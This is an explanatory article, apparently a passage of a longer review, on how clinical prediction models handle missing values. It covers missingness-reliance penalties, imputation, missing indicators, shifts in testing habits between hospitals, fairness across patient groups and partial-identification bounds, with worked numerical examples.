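$$\rho(h, x) = \max_j \mathbf{1}\{h(x) \text{ requires } x_j \text{ and } M_j = 1\}$$

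This equals 1 if the prediction requires at least one missing value and 0 otherwise. A filled-in value still counts as missing. The average over all patients, $\rho(h)$, is the model's missingness reliance. Training looks for the model that minimises

$$E[L(Y, h(X))] + \alpha\, \rho(h)$$

where $L$ measures the prediction error and $\alpha$ sets how much extra error the developer will accept in exchange for lower reliance.

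For example, suppose 800 of 1,000 patients have no lactate result. A tree that splits first on lactate has a reliance of 0.8. A second tree splits first on blood pressure and checks lactate only if the pressure is low. If 150 patients have low pressure and 15 of them lack a lactate result, its reliance is 0.015. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the second tree is better unless its average error is more than 0.0785 higher.

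The measure is simple, but it counts a patient who lacks one minor input the same as a patient who lacks the five most important ones. A reliance of 5% could also mean that the model needs guesses for nearly everyone in some small group, such as uninsured patients. Stempfle suggests that future methods could instead limit the number of missing values used for each person.

### Rules with a built-in substitute

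MINTY, a model by Stempfle and Johansson, adds up points for rules whose conditions are joined by "or". A rule is true if any observed condition is true, even if the others are missing. In their example, MINTY predicts the two-year change in a patient's score on ADAS13, a cognitive test on which higher scores are worse.

| Rule | Points if true | Anna's record | Points given |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMSE at most 26, or Alzheimer's diagnosis | +4 | MMSE 24, no diagnosis | +4 |
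| Tau at most 191, or p-tau at most 17 | −5.2 | Tau 170, p-tau missing | −5.2 |
| Married | +3 | Missing | 0 |

The total is −1.2, so the model predicts a slight improvement. Anna's p-tau is missing, but her tau level already makes the second rule true. The third rule has no substitute for its missing value, so the model treats her as unmarried. If she is married, the total should be +1.8, which predicts decline.

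Either/or rules handle missing values better when a known condition is true than when it is false. If Anna's tau were 250, the first part of the second rule would be false, and we would need her p-tau to tell whether the whole rule is true.

To discourage rules that records often leave unsettled, MINTY minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2 + \sum_k (\gamma\,\rho_{ik} + \lambda_k)\,|\beta_k|\Big]$$

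Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction for patient $i$, $\beta_k$ is the number of points for rule $k$, and $\rho_{ik}$ is 1 if it's impossible to tell from patient $i$'s record whether that rule holds. The penalty $\lambda_k$ favours fewer, shorter rules, while $\gamma$ serves the same purpose as $\alpha$. Training starts with no rules. Each step searches for the either/or rule that best accounts for the remaining errors after penalties, adds it and refits all the points. Training stops when no further rule helps.

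Stempfle and Johansson prove that such rules can predict better than the true linear formula does when missing values are replaced with zeros. The proof assumes that each yes/no input has a near-duplicate, and that one of the two is always present. Roughly speaking, the rules then predict better if the duplicates disagree less often than a "yes" goes missing.

Real substitutes, such as Anna's tau and p-tau, are often missing together. In the Alzheimer's data that Stempfle analysed, one of the recurring patterns of missing values was the absence of tau, p-tau and a third protein, amyloid beta. The rule that MINTY learned from those data instead paired tau with the size of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, which is measured by a different test.

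The table below shows the share of variation explained ($R^2$) and the missingness reliance on three datasets, as Stempfle and Johansson increased $\gamma$.

| Dataset | No penalty | Moderate penalty | Reliance forced to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive decline | 0.64, reliance 0.40 | 0.63, reliance 0.28 | 0.62 |
| House prices | 0.72, reliance 0.61 | 0.72, reliance 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Life expectancy | 0.91, reliance 0.73 | 0.90, reliance 0.61 | 0.00 |

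MINTY predicted cognitive decline about as well as XGBoost did, with a difference within the margin of error, and it used no missing values. XGBoost explained 58% of the variation and relied on missing values for 55% of patients. MINTY used mostly demographic facts and cognitive test scores, which the study recorded for everyone.

In the other two datasets, the researchers deleted 10% of values completely at random, so no input was always present. Forcing reliance on missing values to zero then removes nearly every useful rule, and on life expectancy it left only a constant. Stempfle and Johansson prove that this must happen in large datasets if there is any chance of a record with every value missing. The moderate penalty is therefore the realistic choice for such data, but predictions for about half of the houses and 61% of the life expectancy records still depended on a missing value.

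### Asking for a scan only where there is one

Decision trees avoid some missing values without any penalty, because each patient follows only one path and needs only the values on it. On the cognitive decline data, an ordinary tree had a reliance of 0.08, compared with 0.40 for MINTY without a penalty, though the tree's $R^2$ was only 0.57. *BEST* (2018), an earlier tree method, deliberately used this property by letting one input control access to another that is often missing. In simulations where a fully recorded input determined which values were missing, it was about as accurate as competing methods and needed no imputation.

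Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues add a reliance penalty to ordinary tree training. For each possible split, the algorithm weighs the gain in accuracy against the share of patients at that point in the tree who are missing the value it uses. An input that is missing for most patients overall can therefore still carry a small penalty in a branch where nearly everyone has it.

Doctors order some MRI scans after an abnormal test, a pattern that Stempfle says a tree can exploit. Suppose a clinic gives 1,000 patients a cognitive test and then scans only the 250 with low scores. A tree that begins with an MRI measurement needs a guess for the other 750, so its reliance is 0.75. A tree that begins with the cognitive score and uses the MRI measurement only if the score is low has a reliance of 0.

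The penalty can change which question comes first in the tree. Suppose the MRI question would reduce the error by 0.10 at the top of the tree, and the cognitive score would reduce it by 0.08. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the penalty on the MRI question is 0.075, which lowers its net benefit to 0.025, so the cognitive score goes first. The MRI question has no penalty among patients with low scores, because they all have a scan.

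Avoiding missing values works when doctors decide whom to test from information in the record. In the ideal case, which Stempfle calls observed deterministic data collection, some inputs, such as age, are always present, and recorded results fully determine which patients have the others measured. If the outcome depends only on values that are present for each patient, a tree can be accurate without relying on missing values. But if doctors order tests because of something they noticed and didn't record, no question in the tree can separate patients who have the result from those who don't.

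Part of a tree's reliance on missing values can also come from the order of its tests. Suppose a tree raises an alarm only if lactate is high and blood pressure is low. If it tests lactate first, it can't proceed for a patient without a lactate result, even when normal blood pressure already rules out an alarm. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) rewrite trees as logical conditions that don't depend on the order. The rewritten tree gives an answer exactly when every possible way of filling in the missing values would lead to the same one. They report that this greatly reduces reliance on missing values without changing any of the tree's decisions.

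It is an appealing first step because it doesn't reduce accuracy or require new training. However, it applies to trees that give a yes/no answer. If a tree reports 30% risk in one branch and 12% in another, the missing lactate value usually changes the prediction.

### Why a linear model has to choose for everyone

LASSO, a linear model that drops weak inputs, penalises the size of each weight. Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues' version adds a penalty for each input, and this penalty grows with the share of patients who lack a value for that input. A frequently missing input stays in the model only if it improves predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

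A linear model can't avoid missing values patient by patient. If lactate has a weight of 0.4, the score includes 0.4 times the lactate level for every patient, whatever their blood pressure. The model can either drop lactate for everyone, including patients who have a result, or require it for everyone. An ordinary points score has the same limit, and so does a GAM, which adds $f_j(X_j)$ for each patient. M-GAM can leave out a curve when the value is missing, but it uses the absence as an input to do so.

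Low rates of missing data can also affect most of a linear model's predictions. If each of ten inputs is missing for 10% of patients, independently of the others, 65% of patients lack at least one. On the house price data, where 10% of values were missing, 99% of an ordinary LASSO model's predictions relied on at least one missing value.

Forests and boosted trees are more flexible for each patient, but a patient counts towards reliance if any tree in the model needs a missing value. If each of fifty trees needed a missing value for an independently chosen random 5% of patients, the model's reliance would be 92%. The versions of these models designed to avoid missing values therefore penalise their use when training every tree. This lowers reliance, but a forest is still hard for a person to read.

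### How much accuracy it costs

Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues tested the four kinds of model on six datasets. For trees and random forests, the penalty greatly reduced reliance, while AUCs stayed close to those of the ordinary versions. They also deleted half the values of some inputs in breast cancer data. When values were missing at random (MAR) in up to 40% of the inputs, the linear model that avoids missing values still predicted well, with a reliance of about 25%. AUCs were slightly lower when values were missing not at random (MNAR).

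On the Alzheimer's data, a very large penalty could nearly eliminate reliance on missing values in all four kinds of model, but it could also lower their AUCs. Removing the penalty improved predictions but increased reliance much more, especially for the linear model and the random forest.

Stempfle shows that an extreme penalty can make a tree predict worse, using the example of predicting whether a country's life expectancy is above the median. With no penalty, the tree splits first on adult mortality and has an AUC of 0.90 and a reliance of 0.18. A moderate penalty leaves the first split and the AUC unchanged but cuts reliance to 0.12, partly because the tree also splits on whether the country is in the European Union. With an unlimited penalty, the tree's only split is on whether the country is in Africa, and the AUC falls to 0.67.

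The rule for choosing $\alpha$ also affects how good the results look. Among the models that reached at least 95% of the best AUC, the researchers chose the one with the lowest reliance on missing values. This threshold is looser than it sounds because an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the best AUC is 0.80, the rule accepts 0.76, which gives up 13% of the improvement over guessing. A hospital may reasonably accept that loss for a routine screening score but not for a sepsis alarm.

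### What clinicians do when a value is missing

The main evidence on whether doctors would want models like these also comes from the survey in which French trauma clinicians found an average haemoglobin level useless. Stempfle and colleagues approached 214 clinicians at 29 trauma centres in July and August 2024. Most of the 55 who responded were doctors in anaesthesia or intensive care. The 41-question survey covered their attitudes to AI and how they currently handle missing values, then presented a patient with a missing value and three models of similar accuracy: a risk score, a logistic regression and a decision tree. The final questions were about what readable models lack for clinical use.

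When a value needed for an existing score is missing, many clinicians said they use a plausible value based on the patient's history and condition. Some assume the worst-case value, though one warned that this wastes resources. Others calculate only part of the score or don't use the score at all. One suggested replacing an unavailable clotting test with another, and a MINTY rule similarly uses one variable when another is missing.

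In the patient case, 15 of 23 clinicians said they almost trusted the risk score, and 13 fully or almost trusted the tree. Fifteen were unsure about the linear model or inclined not to trust it. Clinicians chose chained equations in fewer than 10% of cases. They most often chose mean imputation, which they had earlier dismissed, and surrogate splits, which send a patient down the tree using a different input when the usual one is missing. Each received about 35–40% of choices for some models. One clinician said surrogate splits could help "if the substitution is clearly indicated".

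Stempfle and colleagues conclude that clinicians prefer models that can handle missing values without imputation. Their survey supports avoidance less directly than this suggests, because none of its three models had learned to avoid missing values. When asked to choose between kinds of imputation, participants strongly preferred to estimate the value themselves from the rest of the record. Such an estimate is still a guess, but the doctor knows who made it and why. The questionnaire also introduced chained equations as an example of "so-called black box models" with "often non-transparent algorithms", which may have discouraged people from choosing them. The sample was small and self-selected, and the researchers had to impute missing answers to sort participants into groups.

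### What avoidance gives up

A rarely ordered test can be very informative, and a model that avoids it loses that information. In the example of 1,000 otherwise similar emergency patients, a model that avoids lactate would give everyone the average risk of 2.8%, even a patient whose record contains a lactate of 9. In the cognitive decline data, the moderate penalty removed a rule based on tau and another based on FDG, a brain scan that shows glucose use, because both measurements were often missing.

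Stempfle argues that routine measurements such as blood tests, vital signs and patient history often carry enough information, and that developers can adjust the penalty. The cognitive decline results support this, since $R^2$ fell only from 0.64 to 0.62. But Stempfle and Johansson acknowledge that with enough data and unchanged testing habits, the model with no penalty will generally have the smallest error. Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues also accept that missing indicators can do better when the absence of a test is informative.

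Avoidance doesn't remove imputation entirely. The models still use simple fillers, such as zero, the mean or the most common category, during training and for any patient whose prediction depends on a missing value. With a reliance of 5%, one patient in twenty still gets a prediction based on a filler, and these may be the patients whose care was unusual. Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues suggest that a tree could instead stop at the missing value and report the risk of the group the patient has reached. This would bring reliance to zero, but a patient with a low cognitive score and no scan would get the average risk of a group in which nearly everyone was scanned.

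The low reliance also depends on patients' values, outcomes and missingness masks following the same joint distribution in training and in use, as the theory assumes. In the MRI example, the tree that begins with the cognitive score has no reliance on missing values only because every patient with a low score had a scan. At a hospital where such patients wait months for a scan, the tree would need MRI results that are missing. Stempfle replies that a readable model makes such a shift easier to detect and adapt to, but says more research is needed on how changes in missingness affect these models.

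Even when the tree works as intended and avoids using a missing scan in a prediction, the scanning policy still helps determine which questions it contains and where they appear. The cognitive score comes first partly because it is usually recorded, so a doctor shouldn't read the order of questions as a ranking of medical importance. The threshold for the MRI measurement comes only from patients whom someone chose to scan.

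By contrast, *ITU-DESC* (2026), a dementia risk score built from the UK Biobank research cohort, was designed to identify predictors from their recorded values rather than from which measurements were available. Its developers therefore rejected a tree method that handles missing values itself, and replaced each missing value with a random draw from the recorded values of the same variable. Predictors that are often missing can then still be selected, but because the draws ignore the outcome, they weaken those predictors' apparent link with dementia.

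## Whether absence keeps its meaning in other hospitals, patient groups and years

A missing lactate result predicts low risk only as long as doctors skip the test for the same reasons. In the earlier example of 1,000 emergency patients, doctors tested 200, of whom 10% died, and 1% of the other 800 died. Suppose the hospital starts testing everyone. A model that uses only whether a patient had the test then gives all 1,000 a risk of 10%. It predicts 100 deaths, but the patients are no sicker than before, so 28 will die. If the analyser breaks down and nobody has a result, the same model predicts 10 deaths. Adding the lactate results to the model would help in the first case, but its curve for lactate would still be based on patients whose doctors had been worried enough to test them.

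Both changes are missingness shifts. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) uses the term only when the joint distribution of patients' true values and outcomes stays the same. Hospitals also differ in their patients, so the definition covers only the damage caused by differences in measuring habits.

### The risk that moves and the risk that stays

A model can estimate the risk given the recorded values, $P(Y \mid X_{obs})$, or the risk given both those values and which values are missing, $P(Y \mid X_{obs}, M)$. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, call these the missingness-unconditional and missingness-conditional risks. As the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed, they differ only through the factor $P(M \mid Y, X_{obs})$, which depends on the people who decide what to measure. A missingness shift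 changes only that factor.

Model builders must choose whether to include the mask, the record of which values are missing, when they estimate risk. With enough data, a model can learn the risk given the mask under any missingness mechanism, but that risk changes when data-collection habits change. The risk without the mask stays the same when those habits change, but multiple imputation may fail to recover it if values are missing not at random (MNAR).

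Catoire and colleagues describe an emergency department that asks patients whether they take anticoagulants. A patient with a severe brain injury may be unable to answer, so a missing answer raises the predicted risk of such an injury, and a recorded answer lowers it. If the hospital later links its records to those of pharmacies, every patient will have a medication list, including the unconscious ones, and a recorded answer will no longer indicate lower risk. Such a change in how data are recorded can therefore make predictions less accurate even for patients with nothing missing, and prediction intervals tuned on the old data can lose their intended coverage.

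Zhou and colleagues prove that some shifts in missingness don't change the best prediction for a given set of recorded values and blanks. Their proof applies when the model has the mask as an input and values are missing either completely at random or for reasons that depend only on inputs that are always present. A clinic that measures cholesterol in everyone over 40 could therefore lower the age to 30 without making its existing predictions wrong. But the model would then have to extrapolate for 35-year-olds with cholesterol results, because the training data had none. The proof also doesn't cover tests that doctors order on an unrecorded hunch.

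### The feedback loop

A family doctor who thinks a patient's heart is healthy has little reason to measure cholesterol, so a model trained on the practice's records may learn that patients without a result have the best prognosis. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, describes how using such a model could weaken the pattern it depends on. Doctors who use it learn that cholesterol matters to the prediction and start measuring it in patients they would not have tested before, so a missing result no longer implies that a doctor judged the patient healthy.

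Groenwold illustrated the danger with 20,000 synthetic patients. Each had two risk factors, spread evenly between 0 and 1: $X$, which the record might contain, and $U$, which it never did. $U$ can stand for whatever a doctor notices but does not write down. The risk of the outcome was

$$P(Y=1 \mid X, U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{5 - 3X - 5U}}$$

and about 34% of patients had it. The probability that $X$ was missing was

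$$P(M=1 \mid X, U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-3 + 2X + 2U + 4XU}}$$

About half the patients lacked $X$, mostly those with low values of both factors, so a blank was a good sign.

Groenwold predicted the outcome by logistic regression and handled missing values of $X$ in four ways. The first replaced them with zero and the second with the mean, and both added a missing indicator. The third dropped patients without $X$, and the fourth used multiple imputation. A reference model trained and tested on complete data had a c-statistic of 0.663.

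Groenwold then generated another 20,000 patients from the same formulas, varied who had $X$ measured, and applied the models to them. The first figure in each cell below is the c-statistic, and the second is calibration-in-the-large, roughly the amount to add to every patient's log-odds to make the average prediction right. A negative second figure means the predicted risks were too high.

| Who has $X$ measured | Zero plus indicator | Mean plus indicator | Complete cases only | Multiple imputation |
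|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same habits as in training | 0.699; 0.019 | 0.699; 0.023 | 0.618; 0.017 | 0.622; 0.021 |
| Everyone | 0.663; −0.467 | 0.663; −0.467 | 0.663; −0.467 | 0.663; 0.199 |
| A random half | 0.541; 0.119 | 0.541; 0.210 | 0.662; −0.461 | 0.663; 0.207 |
| Nobody | 0.500; 0.782 | – | – | – |

When measurement habits stayed the same, the indicator models beat even the reference model, because a missing value carried information about $U$. When everyone had a measurement, the indicator models ranked patients as well as the reference model did, but their predicted risks were about 10 percentage points too high on average.

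The complete-case model made exactly the same error because, in a regression with one input and an indicator, patients with blanks affect only the indicator's weight. The baseline and the weight of $X$ come entirely from the measured patients, who had unusually high values of $U$. Deleting the indicator would therefore not have fixed the error, and any model that learns only from patients whom doctors chose to measure can make it.

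When a random half of the patients had a measurement, the c-statistic of the indicator models fell to 0.541, little better than guessing. The models gave unmeasured patients a risk of about 20%, the rate among such patients in training, although their true average was now 34%, so they ranked nearly every unmeasured patient below every measured one. Yet the average error was small. When zero replaced the missing values, predictions were about 10 percentage points too high for measured patients and 15 points too low for the rest, but only 2.4 points too low overall.

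Filling in missing values with the mean gave worse calibration than filling them in with zero, although the two models should make identical predictions. This is probably because Groenwold recalculated the mean from the new patients, whose recorded values were lower than those in the training data. Software should keep the fill value from training.

The c-statistic of 0.663 for multiple imputation, when a random half of patients had a measurement, is unrealistically high and makes the method look safer than it is. Groenwold created only one imputed dataset, so the method was a single random imputation. It also used the outcome to impute, apparently in the new patients as well as in training, but a doctor making a prediction does not know the outcome. From the formulas above, the best possible c-statistic with a random half of the values missing and the outcome unknown is about 0.60. The indicator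 models fell short of that by only about half as much as they fell short of 0.663.

### What a printed score changes

Groenwold suggests that the way a model is presented to doctors affects how much their testing changes. An algorithm inside the record system can flag high-risk patients without showing its inputs, so doctors may go on ordering tests as before. A printed score chart lists cholesterol among its inputs, and doctors will probably start measuring it to fill in the chart.

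If so, transparency has a drawback, because people who can read a model can change their behavior in response, and some might exploit it. For example, if a missing lactate result lowers the score, a doctor who wants to keep a patient off a list of high-risk cases has a reason not to order the test.

The evidence for this loop is an argument and a simulation, and Groenwold does not report a hospital where it happened. Hiding the model's inputs from doctors gives limited protection. Doctors may well order more tests for patients the algorithm flags, whether or not they know its inputs, and a new protocol or a cheaper test can change which patients have results even if no one looks at the model.

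McTavish and colleagues argue that a visible term for missingness makes such changes easier to catch, but this depends on what the hospital checks. In Groenwold's simulation, a hospital that knew the model contained a missing indicator could check the patients without a result separately, and would find an outcome rate of 34% instead of 20%. Counting missing values would not be enough, because about half the patients lacked $X$ both before and after measurement became random. Comparing the average prediction with the overall outcome rate would also reveal little, because the errors nearly cancelled.

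That check has to wait for the outcomes, which takes ten years for a ten-year cardiovascular score. In the meantime, the hospital can check whether the patients without a result have become older or sicker by their other measurements. Developers can't hide the inputs of a score that doctors calculate by hand, so they should plan for testing to change.

### The same blank in different patients

A missing value can also mean different things for different patient groups in the same hospital at the same time. Harris, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, studied 6,940 adults in the University of Pennsylvania's health system. Many had no recorded cholesterol or long-term blood sugar. In an ordinary family practice, a missing cholesterol test may mean the doctor saw little risk. Harris and colleagues suggest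 that in people who use stimulants, it may instead mean the patient has lost contact with preventive care.

These patients were not at low risk. Their average age was 45, and 29.6% developed ischaemic heart disease, heart failure or cerebrovascular disease, such as stroke, within three years. However, the study does not compare patients with and without cholesterol results, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The 29.6% is probably too high, because the study included patients who had an event whether or not they returned later, but included those without one only if they came back after three years.

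A missing indicator has the same weight for every patient without a result, whatever the reason the result is missing. Suppose 1,000 patients at a family practice have no cholesterol result. Doctors judged 900 of them healthy, and their risk is 2%. The other 100 have lost touch with care, and their risk is 20%. A model trained on these records gives all 1,000 the average risk of 3.8%, which is nearly twice the true risk for the first group and about a fifth of it for the second. If an addiction clinic with the opposite mix adopts the model, it will still predict 3.8% for patients without a result, but their true average risk is 18.2%. A missing result therefore indicates a different average risk at the clinic, even though doctors treat each kind of patient the same way in both places.

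Harris and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving laboratory tests out of their model. It uses inputs such as age, smoking, blood pressure and the type of stimulant, and its c-statistic was 0.73. Its average predictions matched outcomes in both Black and White patients, but the model was trained on these same patients.

The study also shows that imputation helps little when a record contains little information. Another 761 patients had no blood pressure reading, and the other inputs explained only 11% of the variation in blood pressure. An imputed value could easily have been 37 mmHg too high or too low, so the researchers excluded those patients.

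### Imputation and gaps between groups

Testing also differs between social groups, partly because of unequal access to care and doctors' expectations. In *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) point out that guidelines based on one group can also work poorly for another. Women with heart failure may report fatigue where men more often report chest pain, so a rule that reserves heart scans for people with chest pain leaves more women unscanned.

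A common remedy is to fill in each group's missing values with that group's average. Jeanselme and colleagues prove that this can backfire. Suppose the average recorded weight is 80 kg overall but 90 kg in a minority group, because doctors weigh members of that group only if they look overweight. If the unweighed members really average 75 kg, the overall average is 5 kg too high for them and the group average is 15 kg too high. Nobody can tell from the recorded data which average is better to use, because that depends on the unrecorded weights.

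They then tested whether the choice affects predictions for real patients. They trained logistic regressions on records from 36,296 patients, using 67 laboratory tests from the first day of intensive care to predict death within the following week. Filling blanks with overall averages gave an AUC of 0.745, and filling them with separate averages for Black and non-Black patients gave 0.744. They then supposed that the hospital could give priority care to 30% of patients, and calculated what share of those who died each model would have missed. With overall averages, the model missed a smaller share of Black patients than of other patients, but with separate averages it missed a larger share, even though the AUC barely changed.

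Missing indicators also gave mixed results. Adding them to chained equations raised the AUC from about 0.74 to 0.79. Of the methods compared, this one had the smallest AUC gap between Black and non-Black patients but the largest between publicly and privately insured patients. In simulations, the indicators helped a minority group when doctors chose what to measure based on what they expected to find, but harmed it when the group simply had less access to care.

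The sizes of the gaps in the hospital data are uncertain because the test set contained only about 3,600 patients, and only those who died count towards the share missed. But the reversal is enough reason to follow the paper's main advice, which is to compare each group's results under several imputation methods. Developers can do this without knowing the missing values, since it requires only predictions and outcomes.

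### Missing indicators at a second hospital

Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021), in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, tested how reliable missingness indicators are on 48,336 intensive-care records. They trained recurrent neural networks with and without the indicators, and filled every missing value with zero. For sepsis, they trained the models on 20,336 patients from one US hospital system and tested them on 20,000 from another. The table shows the AUCs.

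| Prediction | Tested at | With indicators | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | Same hospital | 0.842 | 0.830 |
| Stay of more or less than three days | Same hospital | 0.814 | 0.737 |
| Sepsis, judged from the whole stay | Second hospital | 0.907 | 0.889 |
| Sepsis, predicted every hour | Second hospital | 0.757 | 0.766 |

The indicators improved the whole-stay sepsis model at the second hospital, and the Brier score also improved from 0.045 to 0.039. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model generalized despite differences between the hospitals. But it used data from the entire stay, including any tests doctors ordered after they suspected or diagnosed sepsis. Two US hospital systems probably order similar tests in response to sepsis, so similar results at both cannot prove that the indicators reflect illness rather than care.

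The hourly model is closer to what a doctor would use, because each prediction uses only what was in the record by that hour. In this model, the indicators led to earlier detection but also to more false alarms, and the AUC was slightly lower. The confidence intervals overlap, so the indicators brought no clear benefit.

The sepsis data came from a public competition in 2019. Singh and colleagues report that entrants' scores dropped substantially at a third hospital whose data the entrants had never seen. The drop was larger for models with elaborate missingness features than for those with simple indicators or none. The entries differed in many other ways, so the features may not have caused the difference.

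The value of the indicators also varied with age. For predictions of length of stay, indicators raised the AUC from 0.707 to 0.862 for patients aged 35 or under, but only from 0.790 to 0.797 for those aged 55 to 65. For predictions of death, they slightly lowered the AUC in the youngest group, from 0.852 to 0.847. That group had only 268 patients, so its figures are rough, but there are clearly large differences between age groups that a single overall AUC doesn't show.

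### Adapting a model to new habits

A hospital that has outcomes from after the change can recalibrate the model. In Groenwold's simulation, subtracting about 0.47 from every patient's log-odds would have corrected the average prediction when everyone had a measurement. No single correction would have worked when a random half had one, because the predictions were too high for one half and too low for the other. Someone with access to the weights could have fixed this by lowering the baseline by about 0.46 and raising the indicator's weight by about 1.24. This is a strong practical argument for a readable model, since the repair changes only two numbers and anyone can check it.

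Outcomes take time to observe, so other methods use only the new patients' inputs. A hospital that relies on imputation can refit the imputation equations to its own records. In simulations where the missingness mechanism differed between development and testing, Tsvetanova and colleagues found that refitting gave some protection but did not eliminate the bias. The refitted equations are still fitted only to patients who had the measurement.

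Zhou and colleagues address a harder case, in which a 0 in the record may mean either "no" or "not recorded". In a regional US healthcare provider's records, only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 were marked as vaccinated. Public health data put the true figure for the region's adults between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had probably been vaccinated elsewhere, for example at a pharmacy. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the share marked as vaccinated would rise abruptly.

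An invented example shows how such a change affects a model and how an analyst can correct for it. Of 1,000 patients, 800 are vaccinated and have a 2% risk of a hospital stay, while the other 200 are unvaccinated and have a 10% risk. The old records mark only 400 patients as vaccinated.

1. Under the old form, 8 of the 400 marked patients have a hospital stay. So do 28 of the 600 unmarked ones, a rate of 4.7%.
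2. The new form identifies all 800 vaccinated patients. The 200 who remain unmarked have a risk of 10%, but the old model still predicts 4.7% for them.
3. The analyst sees that the share of marked patients has doubled. If the old form missed vaccinations at random, twice as many of the patients with a hospital stay would now carry the mark, 16 instead of 8.
4. That leaves 20 of the 36 stays among the 200 unmarked patients, which gives the correct risk of 10%.

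The analyst needs neither outcomes from after the change nor the number of vaccinations the old form missed. Zhou and colleagues prove that this correction is possible in general when the gaps are random, and derive a formula for adjusting linear models. This assumption is strong. If people who use pharmacies are healthier than people who have their injections in hospital, the correction will be wrong. It will also be wrong if more people really have had the vaccine, because a successful campaign looks the same as better record-keeping.

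A model can perform much worse at another hospital if nothing corrects for the change in which values are missing. Zhou and colleagues describe a case with two identical inputs, where the first hospital nearly always records one and the second nearly always records the other. The best linear model at the first hospital puts almost all its weight on the input that the second lacks, so at the second hospital it does no better than predicting the average for everyone. Short models are especially vulnerable to this because they tend to keep only one of two similar measurements. A rule that accepts either measurement, like those in MINTY, would be safer.

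A more ambitious method is to train a model to predict testing habits as well as the outcome. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, introduce DeepJoint, a recurrent neural network that predicts how long a patient will survive, when the next laboratory tests will take place and which tests they will be. Predicting the tests is meant to make the network depend less on quirks in how patients are tested. The theoretical argument for this assumes that the change in testing is extremely small.

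Researchers tested DeepJoint on 31,692 intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital, where patients who arrived at weekends and did well had fewer kinds of test than similar weekday patients. For each method, they trained one model on weekday admissions and another on weekend admissions, then tested both on weekend patients. The c-statistics of the two DeepJoint models differed by 0.011 on average. The average difference was also 0.011 for a network simply given missing indicators and the time since the last test as inputs, and 0.016 for one that ignored testing patterns. The standard deviations were between 0.009 and 0.012, so these results do not show a clear difference between the methods.

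Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that ignoring testing patterns makes a model transfer less well, contrary to the common advice to leave them out. Their figures are too close to establish this, but they don't support the common advice either. A weekend at the same hospital is a mild change compared with a move to another country or a new testing protocol. DeepJoint is also a neural network, so a doctor could not check how it uses testing patterns.

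## Whether data can separate a patient's condition from the decision to test

Suppose doctors order a lactate test for 400 of 1,000 emergency patients, and 120 of the results are high. If none of the 600 untested patients had high lactate, the rate of high lactate among all 1,000 is 12%. If all 600 had it, the rate is 72%. An analyst who assumes that values are missing at random (MAR) and has no other variables to use applies the tested patients' rate to everyone and gets 30%. An analyst who assumes that untested patients have normal levels gets 12%.

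Imputation methods make such choices too. Chained equations give an answer like 30%, and normal-value imputation gives 12%. A doctor who reads a lactate curve as a fact about lactate relies on one of these choices, because the curve can describe patients' condition only if something separates high lactate from a doctor's suspicion of it.

### How far the count can be narrowed

The range from 12% to 72% requires no assumption about why doctors ordered the tests. Its width, 60 percentage points, equals the share of patients without a result. Data from ten million patients with the same proportions would give the same range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce this sort of uncertainty.

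Many researchers find such ranges too wide to use. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers in 1953 and gave them up because they were often so conservative. Manski (2026) defends such bounds in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. Manski argues that researchers who adopt a strong assumption to get a single number give in to "the lure of incredible certitude", and knows of no good reason to think that the simplest hypothesis is more likely to be true.

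A weaker assumption can still narrow the range a lot. If doctors are at least as likely to test a patient with high lactate as one with normal lactate, the rate among untested patients can't exceed 30%, so the overall share lies between 12% and 30%. The two analysts' answers are the ends of this range. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) applies similar reasoning to early COVID-19 testing, and its bounds fairly soon ruled out a death rate as low as flu's. But the assumption does not suit a test like cholesterol, which doctors may skip in very ill patients.

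Recording why each value is missing also helps, as *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) found for HIV prevalence in Malawi. Suppose the laboratory lost 100 of the 600 missing lactate results at random after doctors had ordered the tests. Those patients should resemble the tested ones, so about 30 of them had high lactate. Only the other 500 remain unknown, so the range shrinks to 15–65%.

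### Why the records cannot choose

The table shows three possible explanations of the same lactate records.

| Untested patients with high lactate | Share of all patients with high lactate | Chance of a test if lactate is high | Chance of a test if lactate is normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 of 600 | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| None | 12% | 100% | 32% |
| All 600 | 72% | 17% | 100% |

The values are MAR in the top row and missing not at random (MNAR) in the other two. Yet all three explanations produce 120 high results, 280 normal results and 600 blanks. A statistical test uses only those records, so it must give the same result in all three cases.

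More variables do not generally solve the problem. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, start from an MNAR model fitted to incomplete data. They keep everything it implies about the recorded values and replace only its predictions of the missing ones. In the new model, patients with the same recorded values have the same distribution of missing values, regardless of which values are missing. The two models fit the records equally well but predict the missing values differently.

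Their example is a survey of 2,074 people a month before Slovenia's vote on independence in December 1990, in which many answered "don't know". Depending on how those people would vote, support could have been anywhere from 69.4% to 90.4%. Nine models with different assumptions about the "don't know" answers gave estimates from 74.1% to 89.2%. Four models fit the recorded answers perfectly but gave different estimates. The missing-at-random (MAR) counterparts of those four all gave 89.2%, and the actual result was 88.5%.

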